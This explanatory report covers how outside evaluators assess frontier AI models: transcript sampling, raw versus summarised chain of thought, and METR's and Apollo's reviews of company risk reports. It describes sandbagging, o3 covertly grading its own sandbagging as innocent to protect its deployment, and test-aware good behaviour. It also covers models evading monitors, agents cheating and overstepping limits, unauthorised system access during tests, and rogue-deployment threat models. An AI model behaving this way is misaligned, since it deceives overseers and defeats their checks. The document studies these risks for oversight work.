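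The team should write down its sampling rule before anyone starts reading. The rule should specify the full list of transcripts, how they are grouped, how many to read from each group, how to select them at random, when to stop, and how to handle transcripts that are missing or that readers can't classify. The calculations here don't cover runs that never reached the list of 10,000.

The rule for when to stop reading can bias the estimated rate. Suppose a reader goes through the transcripts in random order, stops at the first case and reports one divided by the number read, so that a case in the tenth transcript gives 10%. If the true rate were 0.5%, this method would report 2.7% on average, more than five times the true rate. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work applying prediction-powered inference to AI evaluation assumes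 a sampling scheme that doesn't depend on earlier results. Methods exist for sampling that does depend on them, but they need a record of how each choice was made.

Readers should still be free to follow up anything alarming, as long as the team keeps those extra readings out of the estimated rate. If the claim is that the agent never deletes records without permission, one confirmed case disproves it, however the reader found it. But it gives very little information about how often such deletions happen. Even if it were the only case in a random sample of 300, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1 to about 180 cases in the 10,000 transcripts.

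## Hidden reasoning: the raw chain of thought or a summary of it

Unlike the readers in that example, evaluators of many leading models can't see everything the model wrote, because the developer withholds the chain of thought. OpenAI did not show it for o1, its first reasoning model (a model that works through a problem in text before answering). eWeek's *AI Might ‘Scheme’ Less Thanks to This OpenAI Research* reports that in June 2025 Google removed a view that had let developers follow its models' reasoning. Customers who connect their own software to recent Claude or GPT models get a summary written by a second AI model.

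Developers give three main reasons for not showing users the raw chain of thought. Competitors could use it to train rival models. It is also unfiltered, so it may contain things the developer would not allow in an answer. And if users saw it, the developer would be tempted to train the model to make its reasoning presentable, which might teach the model to leave out signs of misbehavior without behaving any better. OpenAI aims to avoid strong training pressure on the chain of thought so that it stays informative.

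These are reasons to hide the raw chain of thought from the public, but not from an evaluator who signs a confidentiality agreement. The third is a reason to give evaluators access, because the text is worth protecting only if someone reads it.

### Who has read the raw text

Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, read the reasoning of o3 and o4-mini for a joint study with OpenAI in 2025. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), the access was rate-limited and lasted only as long as the project. Apollo also read GPT-5's reasoning before OpenAI released the model. When the UK AI Security Institute tested whether four models would sabotage safety research, it had the full chain of thought for the three Anthropic models but not for GPT-5.

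METR had access to the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account (METR, 2026). METR understood that the staff were checking only for confidential material, and it changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

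### What Apollo and OpenAI saw

The joint study, Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), was about *scheming*, in which an AI covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Current models don't do this coherently, so the researchers counted a simpler behaviour, *covert actions*, in which the model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to the task. They measured how often o3 and o4-mini did this in 26 evaluations, before and after training both models to apply written rules against deception.

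In one test, o3 had to grade a transcript of itself sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) on an earlier test. The instructions implied that an honest grade would stop its deployment. In rare cases, o3 recognised the sandbagging, reasoned that nobody could check its reasoning, and graded the transcript as innocent. Someone who saw only the grade could take it for a mistake. In other runs, o3 graded the transcript honestly, but only because it had worked out that the situation was a test, a reason the grade alone would not have shown.

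Every test had an automatic yes-or-no check on the model's actions, but a confused model could trip the check by accident. In his talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn explains that six people therefore spent several full days reading the reasoning behind the flagged runs. They confirmed a case only if the text contained a statement of intent plain enough to convince a sceptic, such as that the model would lie to reach a goal. Hobbhahn estimates that a looser rule would have roughly doubled the reported rates, so reading the raw text cleared the model in about half of the flagged runs.

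The team did not leave this job to an AI, because critics could then have questioned the AI's instructions. Hobbhahn also thought a word search would have been useless, since a model can reason about lying in many different words.

By the strict count, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. A model that behaved just as badly but wrote less about its intentions would also have scored lower on this count. Writing less is unlikely to explain a thirtyfold fall, though, because Hobbhahn estimates that the looser count fell about as steeply.

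A more serious doubt is that some of the improvement may be good behaviour under observation. In 2.3% of runs before the training and 4.5% afterwards, o3 stated in its reasoning that it was being tested. For o4-mini the share rose from 0.9% to 5.5%. To find out whether this mattered, the researchers edited o3's reasoning. When they removed the passages about being tested and let the model continue, covert actions rose from 13% to 24%. When they inserted such passages into runs that had none, the rate fell from 24% to 18%. This experiment required the raw reasoning rather than a summary, because the model has to continue from its own text.

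### Words with no settled meaning

The researchers could read the raw text but did not find it easy to understand. Even before the training against scheming, o3 used "disclaim", "vantage" and "overshadow" in ways they could not explain. It also left out connecting words. Hobbhahn says the longest chain of thought was about as long as *Macbeth*, and that one chain contained an unrelated poem. The model sometimes weighed options for pages and then acted without giving a reason.

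OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) followed up on one of these problems and found that, as training went on, a version of o3 increasingly used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be grading or supervising it. The researchers noticed this only through extensive manual reading, because the words are ordinary and don't stand out the way "overshadow" does. A scanner looking for "test" or "evaluation" would have missed them.

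The same model used "Redwood" for almost anything to do with AI safety. METR had noticed that GPT-5 sometimes correctly identified that it was in a test but attributed the test to the wrong organisation, such as Redwood Research. GPT-5 may have misidentified who was testing it, or it may just have been using "Redwood" as an odd name for a safety test.

Evaluators also have to decide what to count as a model's "awareness" of being tested, because a headline figure could mean different things. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 reasoned about how its behaviour would be graded in 48% of samples but recognised a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as intended) in only 14%.

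Apollo first reported that GPT-5 was less deceptive in samples where it recognised such a test. After giving its AI grader clearer definitions and reanalysing the data, Apollo found that the pattern came from differences between the tests, some of which produced more awareness and less deception than others. Within most tests, awareness and deception were not significantly linked, so Apollo withdrew its claim that this was clear evidence of GPT-5 behaving better because it recognised a test. In one test, a stricter definition of deception cut the measured rate from 57% to 2.1%. Apollo could make these corrections because it had GPT-5's reasoning and not just a count of the grader's original labels.

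### What reasoning added to METR's view of GPT-5

METR concluded in 2025 that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to pose risks through automated AI research or "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself and operates outside human control. METR restated this when it evaluated a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The argument depends on GPT-5 having tried its best, because a model that fails on purpose can score low on tasks it is able to do.

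According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's chain of thought helped METR judge that strategic underperformance was unlikely, and also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist about whether the measurements could be misleading made METR more confident.

The *Progress Report* doesn't give the AI reviewer's sensitivity, but METR had some indirect evidence. In separate research, METR gave models clues to questions they couldn't otherwise answer. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough for a scanner to detect that the model had used it. Deliberately failing a long software task believably probably takes some planning, so the result is encouraging for that kind of sandbagging, but less so for deliberate wrong answers to short questions.

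Outsiders have to take part of this on trust. Lucas Sato of METR said that the public version of the GPT-5 report omits some longer extracts from the reasoning and details of the checklist, but that none of the redactions affected the conclusions.

### Raw text compared with a summary

The closest work to a direct comparison is an early study by METR (2026), which gave AI agents one of six main tasks, such as extracting a secret from a small model, and one of nine side tasks to complete without being noticed. Other AI models acted as scanners, with thresholds set to give false alarms on 5% of innocent runs. The table shows the average share of successful side tasks that the scanners caught.

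| Agent | Form of its reasoning | Caught without the reasoning | Caught with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Raw | 52% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Summary | 72% | 78% |

These are METR's corrected figures from July 2026. The earlier ones had put the gain for GPT-5 at 58 percentage points instead of 28.

Seeing GPT-5's raw reasoning makes a clean result noticeably more reliable. If one run in five contained a side task, a GPT-5 run that scanners marked clean would have an 11% chance of containing one when they saw only the actions, and a 5% chance when they also saw the raw reasoning. For Sonnet, adding the reasoning summary would lower the chance only from 6.9% to 5.5%.

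The experiment can't show that summarising destroyed most of the value of Sonnet's reasoning, because the agents were different and so were the runs that METR could include. Sonnet's actions also more often revealed what it was doing, so its reasoning had less to add. Under OpenAI's terms, METR could use only OpenAI models to scan the GPT-5 runs with visible reasoning, and only tasks that were already public.

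A proper comparison would give the same scanner the same runs twice, once with the raw reasoning and once with a summary. No published study appears to have done this for misbehaviour. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes related work by Algaba and colleagues on whether summaries and full reasoning help a reader predict if an answer is correct. How much they helped depended heavily on the reader's capability and whether it could see the original prompt. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that Claude models' hidden reasoning was about five times as long as the summary shown to users, and that one summary covered only closing remarks about the answer's format.

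The claim that summaries drop warning signs is an inference. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) suggests that a summary may remove hesitation, backtracking and self-correction, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was, but does not test this. Such omissions seem likely to measurably affect the kind of evidence Apollo used, since a confirmed case could rest on a sentence or two in a very long text. For example, if summaries kept only half of GPT-5's statements about alignment tests, Apollo would have measured 7% instead of 14%.

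A summary is still useful to an evaluator who has the raw chain of thought, because it can help them find the passages worth reading. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people looking for errors in AI reasoning found the raw text long, repetitive and badly organised, and some complained that it had no summary.

### When the reasoning doesn't explain the answer

Raw reasoning is less valuable when it is a poor guide to what produced the answer, as it sometimes is. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) tested a model on grade-school maths problems whose written steps can be verified. The share of correct answers that came with invalid reasoning rose from 0.5% on problems of depth 15 to 7.5% at depth 20 and 31.6% at depth 23. On the hardest of these problems, then, the model often reached the correct answer without the valid argument a reader would expect.

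This objection is strong against treating the chain of thought as an account of how a model works, but weaker against reading it. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight* separates *faithfulness*, whether a written step reflects the computation behind the output, from *monitorability*, which depends on the reader as well as the text. An evaluator looking for deception doesn't need every step to be faithful, as long as a deceptive model usually writes something that reveals the deception. When OpenAI measured monitorability, scanners given only actions and outputs did far worse than those that read the reasoning. Most leading reasoning models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable, and longer reasoning made them easier to monitor.

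But nobody knows how long this will last. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that a model may reason in writing because the task is too hard to do otherwise, or only because it tends to, and that tendency could disappear with different training.

As a result, an evaluator learns much more from finding a stated intention than from finding none. If a model writes that it will lie and then lies, that is strong evidence that the lie was deliberate. When no such plan appears, the model may be honest or may have left the plan out of its written reasoning. In one of OpenAI's tests, which tempts a model to falsify records, reasoning about oversight and grading fell from 54.9% of samples late in one stage of o3's training to 2.7% in the released model. Misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had better motives or had stopped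 stating the old ones.

METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed worse misbehavior. If future models misbehave much less, METR could become more worried, because the models might have learned to escape detection. METR thinks it is impossible to check for this in an ordinary evaluation before release.

### GPT-6 Astra

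On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reasoning that was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed it to evade the scanners, it could underperform on evaluations without being detected. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's official documentation as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. Astra's greater control weakens a limitation that OpenAI had found reassuring in its earlier *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*.

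OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also says that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. Astra's reasoning reveals less, so some of that drop may reflect missed misbehaviour rather than better behaviour. This effect is probably limited, because a scanner can catch much serious misbehaviour from actions alone.

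Fortune (2026) reports that some outside experts are concerned about Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design that runs the same part of the network repeatedly and so can do more work without writing it down. They mainly feared that other companies would take the design further, and did not necessarily blame it for Astra's own lower monitorability. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

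### Which claims need the raw text

Evaluators don't need the chain of thought to establish what an agent did. Tool calls and their results show whether it deleted a record or paid a refund, and they also show much of the cheating. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed an expected answer, which would invalidate the run whatever the model was thinking. The treatment of such cases greatly changed METR's estimate of how long a task, measured in human working time, Sol can complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted as success.

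Claims about intent, awareness of being tested and deliberate underperformance (sandbagging) are hard to support from actions alone, because the same action can have an innocent explanation. An evaluator who claims that a model lied on purpose should be able to point to the passage in the chain of thought and to the action that followed. Unusual patterns in the scores can suggest sandbagging, but they seldom show whether the model was unwilling or unable to do better.

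To support the opposite claim, that a model was not sandbagging, an evaluator needs more than the raw text. It also needs to know how often its readers or scanners catch sandbagging in that particular model, and it needs evidence from outside the chain of thought. For Sol, METR also looked at other benchmark results and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI concluded from Astra that auditors need methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

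An evaluator who has only summaries can still quote any admission in them that the model recognised a test. If there is none, the evaluator can accurately report only that the summaries did not mention a test, not that the model failed to recognise one.

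## Outside reviews of AI companies' own risk reports

Some evaluators work mainly from a document the developer wrote. Anthropic publishes reports arguing that its models pose little risk of catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several of them since 2025. Most of the evidence in these reports comes from Anthropic, so METR had to work out which claims it could check and which it had to take on trust.

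### What METR could check in 2025

The first of these reports, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was about sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Its three main claims were that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

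According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of an internal review and some sample data from its alignment tests. METR also sent Anthropic an *assurance checklist* of assumptions to confirm or deny in writing. One assumption was that nobody had seen the model underperform on purpose during training.

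In its first response to the checklist, Anthropic said that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. Such pressure can make the chain of thought less informative. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR needed only a good question to reveal the mistake, but it depended on Anthropic to find the answer.

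METR tried to check the written answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. That person's account broadly matched the company's. This is a weak check. If one in five well-informed employees knew something that contradicted the answers, a single interview would miss it 80% of the time, and ten would miss it about 11% of the time. These figures also assume that the employees are chosen at random, which volunteers are not.

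METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of *effective compute*, which measure how much more computation went into a model after allowing for better algorithms. The estimates helped to rule out a dramatic jump in ability between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4. METR could see the estimates, which were redacted for the public and were among the few redactions that METR considered material to its assessment.

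METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about hidden goals. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could hardly conceal a deceptive motive, because it would have to plan the concealment without writing anything down. METR replied that concealment might take no planning, since training could make it a habit. METR still agreed that the risk was low, partly because Opus 4's abilities were limited.

### Agreeing with the conclusion but not with every premise

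For the next report, on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic showed METR five passages it had removed from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) also draws on METR's own tests. While measuring how long a task Opus 4.6 could complete, METR had found 19 cheating runs, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had checked the two models differently.

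METR had two major objections. First, Anthropic's alignment tests relied on artificial scenarios that METR expected the model to be able to recognise as artificial. Good behaviour in these tests was therefore weak evidence unless Anthropic also studied how often the model recognised a test and how that changed its behaviour. Second, METR saw very little evidence that put an upper limit on the model's ability to act autonomously.

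Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. METR rated its agreement with this claim as "Uncertain", but agreed with the overall conclusion that the risk was "very low but not negligible". These ratings are compatible because a model that hides its goals may still lack the ability to do much to pursue them. But someone who read only the overall conclusion would not know that METR doubted an important part of the argument.

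METR added that its confidence came partly from the public having used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That evidence didn't exist when Anthropic released the model, so the review supports the conclusion in March 2026 better than it supports the decision to release the model in February.

Some of the evidence stayed private. Anthropic told METR that its experiments on whether the model could secretly complete side tasks had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about this ability and slightly more worried about undetected errors in other experiments. In other cases, METR dropped an objection because of a private answer. METR marked these cases, but readers often can't tell what the answer was.

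Anthropic revised its report in response to METR's earlier review, and METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. In its review of the revised text, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR still rated the claim about hiding goals "Uncertain". METR (2026) published both reviews and recommends the earlier one, which preserves a record of what Anthropic originally wrote.

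### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff to argue that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of them thought so. The system card, a longer document Anthropic published about the model, showed that three of the 16 had at first said this was likely and two had said it was already possible. Anthropic had then contacted those five to clarify their answers.

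In March, METR wrote that all five had changed their answers after this follow-up. It then reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which also relied on the survey, and learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) corrects the result to fifteen people who put the chance below 50% and one who gave no direct answer. METR had repeated the error until Anthropic gave it more detail, and even then it saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

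The survey's design matters more than the missing answer. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the result would have looked just as reassuring if all 16 people had thought the chance was 40%. METR also objected that the survey's wording might have encouraged low answers, and that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it. A reviewer can spot problems like these by reading the questions and the argument, without seeing any raw outputs.

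METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but judged that the report's evidence did not establish this. Based on that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed. It based its agreement on its own evaluations and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had substantially automated a dangerous field of research.

### How much access METR had

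METR's access to non-public information has varied a great deal between reviews. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its August 2026 report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed two weeks later and drew on extensive non-public data that Anthropic shared. In the second review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

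| Review published | What Anthropic gave METR besides the public report | Anthropic's rights before publication |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Unredacted report, sample test data, internal review, written answers, one interview | Check for confidential information |
| March 2026 | Redacted passages, internal review, written answers | Redact or veto |
| May 2026 | Survey questions, summaries of follow-ups, some internal monitoring results | Redact or veto |
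| 20 October 2026 | Internal version of the report | Redact or veto |
| 5 November 2026 | Private version of the report and extensive non-public data | Redact non-public information |

The last two reviews dealt with different sections of the August report, so comparing them doesn't show how much difference the extra access made.

### Four companies and METR's own tests

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, was its own risk assessment, not a review of a company's. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought. They also shared non-public information, such as how they used AI internally. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly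 could start a small one but lacked the means to make it highly robust.

METR's progress report for March to June 2026 lists the evidence behind its main findings. That evidence came from METR's tests, the companies, and public sources such as system cards.

| Finding | METR's own tests | Information from the companies |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can complete some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but are weaker at strategy and stealth | Four METR benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks | How the companies use agents |
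| On hard tasks, agents routinely deceive people or overstep their limits to finish or seem to finish | Cheating in METR's tasks | Privately reported incidents, training incentives, the companies' own experiments |
| The most advanced models rely on written reasoning for hard tasks | Benchmarks without reasoning, experiments on misleading reasoning | Model architecture, statements about training |

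The finding about software projects would largely stand without the information the companies gave METR, because METR had set agents difficult tasks and seen the results. Its tests also show that agents cheat. METR depended much more on the companies to learn how often agents misbehave in daily work there.

METR was not aware of any agent taking egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. This is weaker evidence than a positive finding, because METR could know only about incidents that were public, happened in its own tests, or had been noticed and reported by a company.

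METR describes the architecture information as crucial to its finding about written reasoning, because it showed that the companies' best models could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. Benchmarks can show that a model does worse without its chain of thought, but they can't establish that long hidden reasoning is impossible. METR also relied on statements that the companies had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. A company can be mistaken about its own training, as Anthropic's first answer to the 2025 checklist showed.

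None of the four companies could veto the public report, but each approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose. A company could withdraw silently until it gave that approval, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. METR acknowledges that it sometimes left out unflattering claims when they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its judgement calls. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. The report is therefore more useful as an account of the industry than as a guide to any one company.

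### Why companies limit access

Trade secrets are the most common reason for redactions in the reports that METR reviewed. In 2025, Anthropic removed details of how it trains its models and filters their training data, and METR agreed that the details would plausibly help competitors. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* adds that companies fear evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. One proposal is to stop people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, which would protect secrets but make it harder for an evaluator to compare companies. Some trade secrets are also facts that a reviewer needs, such as Anthropic's compute estimates.

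Security is another concern, because each additional copy of sensitive material gives attackers another opportunity to steal it. METR's *Updates* reports that attackers stole one of the group's access keys for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Transcripts from tests of hacking or weapons knowledge may also contain instructions that would help an attacker. Anthropic cited public safety for one of its five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report. METR accepted that redaction but suggested that its label also mention operational security.

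A company can reduce all three risks by having vetted evaluators read raw outputs on its own premises and computers, so that no copies leave the building.

### Redaction statements and attestations

When a company redacts part of its risk report, a reviewer who has read the full text can tell the public whether the redactions mattered. METR looks at how much the company removed, whether its stated reasons hold up, whether it weighed them reasonably against the public interest, and whether any redaction is material to METR's disagreements. For Opus 4.6, METR reported that the redacted information had little influence on its conclusions.

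A redaction statement covers only text that the company wrote and then removed. Anthropic's section on automated research had no specific redactions for METR to assess, although it relied substantially on non-public evidence. A reader who saw "no redactions" could easily think nothing was missing.

An *attestation* is a company's formal statement that something is true. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes a rule on attestations from OpenAI's November 2026 agreement with Apollo Research. Apollo may publish something it learned from talking to employees only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. An attestation makes the company answerable for a claim, which a remark in a meeting does not. But it is still the company's word, and the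 rule gives OpenAI some control over what Apollo can publish from employees' accounts.

### How far the companies have kept their September pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this. Reuters' sources said that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

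By mid-October, Anthropic had largely kept its promise for one evaluator, METR. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios modelos* (2026) reports that six METR researchers received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. Other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of three tiers still need Anthropic's approval to publish.

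Anthropic first named Faculty, which the consultancy Accenture owns, as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it free access to models.

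OpenAI has gone less far, giving outside evaluators much less access than an employee has. On 16 November it signed agreements with the research groups METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire for short projects with an agreed scope. thezvi notes that the evaluators can't read the company's internal messages and that OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the projects covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

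The OpenAI agreements include some raw outputs. METR can sample rollouts from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and from related evaluations, and it can choose its own searches of them. Apollo gets relevant training data, evaluation results and behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged. At Anthropic, access on a par with the risk teams should include transcripts of internal tests, but the agreement excludes customer data and details of model architecture. The architecture exclusion could matter for questions like the one METR answered with architecture information in the Frontier Risk Report.

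Access to employees also depends on whether they feel free to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed the account of one of the two men. Either way, the dismissals may make other employees more cautious with evaluators.

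### What a reviewer can learn without raw outputs

A careful reader can check whether a risk report contradicts itself or the company's other documents. For example, Anthropic's claim that none of the 16 employees thought Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher seemed much less convincing when compared with their original answers in the system card.

The reader can also ask whether the evidence, even if accurate, supports the claim. In 2025, Anthropic cited trials in which auditors had found misbehaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. METR didn't dispute the result, but argued that the misbehaviour was so broad and easy to trigger that finding it was weak evidence that the auditors would catch something rarer or more subtle.

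Reviewers can also spot what a report leaves out. METR noticed that the Opus 4.6 report never specified how much misaligned behaviour would count as evidence of dangerous goals. The report also did not list one of the assumptions it depended on, that no other major AI developer was using Claude at scale. When METR asked about a scan of training environments for bad incentives, it learned that the scan had failed to run on 4% of them. Anthropic staff had done a basic check of those environments, which substantially reassured METR.

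### What only the records can settle

A reviewer who can't read the raw outputs can't verify whether the company labelled its transcripts correctly, whether the examples it quotes are typical, or whether it found everything important.

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them with an AI search of about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling material for METR. These transcripts included a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

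METR had finished its review of the Opus 4.6 report in March. It had suspected that misbehaviour similar to what it already knew about might have gone undetected, but it could not have found this incident in the report, because Anthropic did not yet know about it. The incident doesn't prove METR's suspicion right, since Claude's instructions described the test as a simulation with no internet access. But it was relevant evidence about the model that no reviewer of the report had.

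Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is reassuring, but finding all four is compatible with a search that catches as few as 47% of such incidents. An outside evaluator would need access to the transcripts to estimate that percentage more precisely.

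## Private conversations that evaluators may not read

The access that Anthropic gave METR in 2026 excludes customer data, and this exclusion is easier to justify than most redactions. A user who described an illness to Claude or pasted in an employer's contract has not agreed to let an evaluator read that conversation. A confidentiality agreement can protect a company's trade secrets, but it doesn't let the company consent for its users. Yet these conversations are the best evidence of how often a model harms its users.

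Anthropic tried to get around this with Clio, a system for studying millions of conversations without having people read them (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). Anthropic still uses the system, which it renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026, according to an update to its announcement (Anthropic, *Clio*, 2024).

### From conversations to group descriptions

In the 2024 version, Clio processed a sample of conversations in five steps.

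1. A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user asked for. Each answer is at most two sentences long and should leave out names and other identifying details.
2. Software turns each answer into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. A standard algorithm called k-means then groups answers with similar numbers.
3. Clio discards groups that contain too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
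4. A larger model reads 50 randomly chosen answers from each remaining group, along with 50 similar answers from outside it, and writes a name and a two-sentence description for the group.
5. A model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description contains private details.

Analysts see each group's description and some figures, such as its size and the languages its members used. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. They did not publish the minimum group size. They also kept the number of groups secret, because someone planning coordinated abuse could use it to work out how much would go unnoticed.

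### Where a rare case disappears

Suppose in one conversation out of a million, a user asks about sleeping pills and Claude recommends a dangerous dose. The first step records only the answer to a question about what the user asked for, so it loses the wording of Claude's reply. The answer to a different question could record that the advice was dangerous, but it still wouldn't include the wording.

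The conversation can then disappear in two ways. K-means puts every conversation into some group, so this one will probably join many ordinary questions about sleep. If the group has 1,000 members, there is a 5% chance that the larger model reads this conversation's summary. Even then, the model is instructed to choose a name that reflects most of the group, not just one or two members. If the conversation instead ends up in a tiny group, Clio discards that group in the third step.

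Clio can also rate how concerning each conversation is, from 1 to 5. But if one conversation in a group of 1,000 is rated 5 and the rest are rated 1, the group's average is only 1.004. Counting the 5s would keep that conversation visible, although nobody could tell from the count whether its rating was correct.

Rare harms require very large samples. If a type of harm occurs in one conversation in 100,000, Clio needs about five million conversations to reach a minimum group size of 50, even if every case lands in the same group. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse and can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

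But grouping conversations can reveal misuse that someone reading them one at a time would miss. Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but together they revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam, and Anthropic banned the accounts.

### What the validation covered

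To test Clio, Anthropic staff read some real conversations and compared 200 of them with Claude's summaries. They judged 93% of the summaries accurate for randomly chosen conversations and 98% for those that safety tools had flagged. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations left out some of the user's requests, though they usually kept the more harmful ones. These results are encouraging, but existing tools had already caught the flagged conversations, and the 100 random conversations were too few to show how Clio handles rare misuse that those tools miss.

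A larger test used 19,476 synthetic conversations that Claude wrote in 15 languages, covering 20 known topics such as financial planning. Clio grouped the conversations and assigned each group to one of the topics. It put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set of 19,488 conversations about 18 harmful topics, such as making illegal drugs, its accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to overlap between the topics and partly to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which probably also made the synthetic conversations worse.

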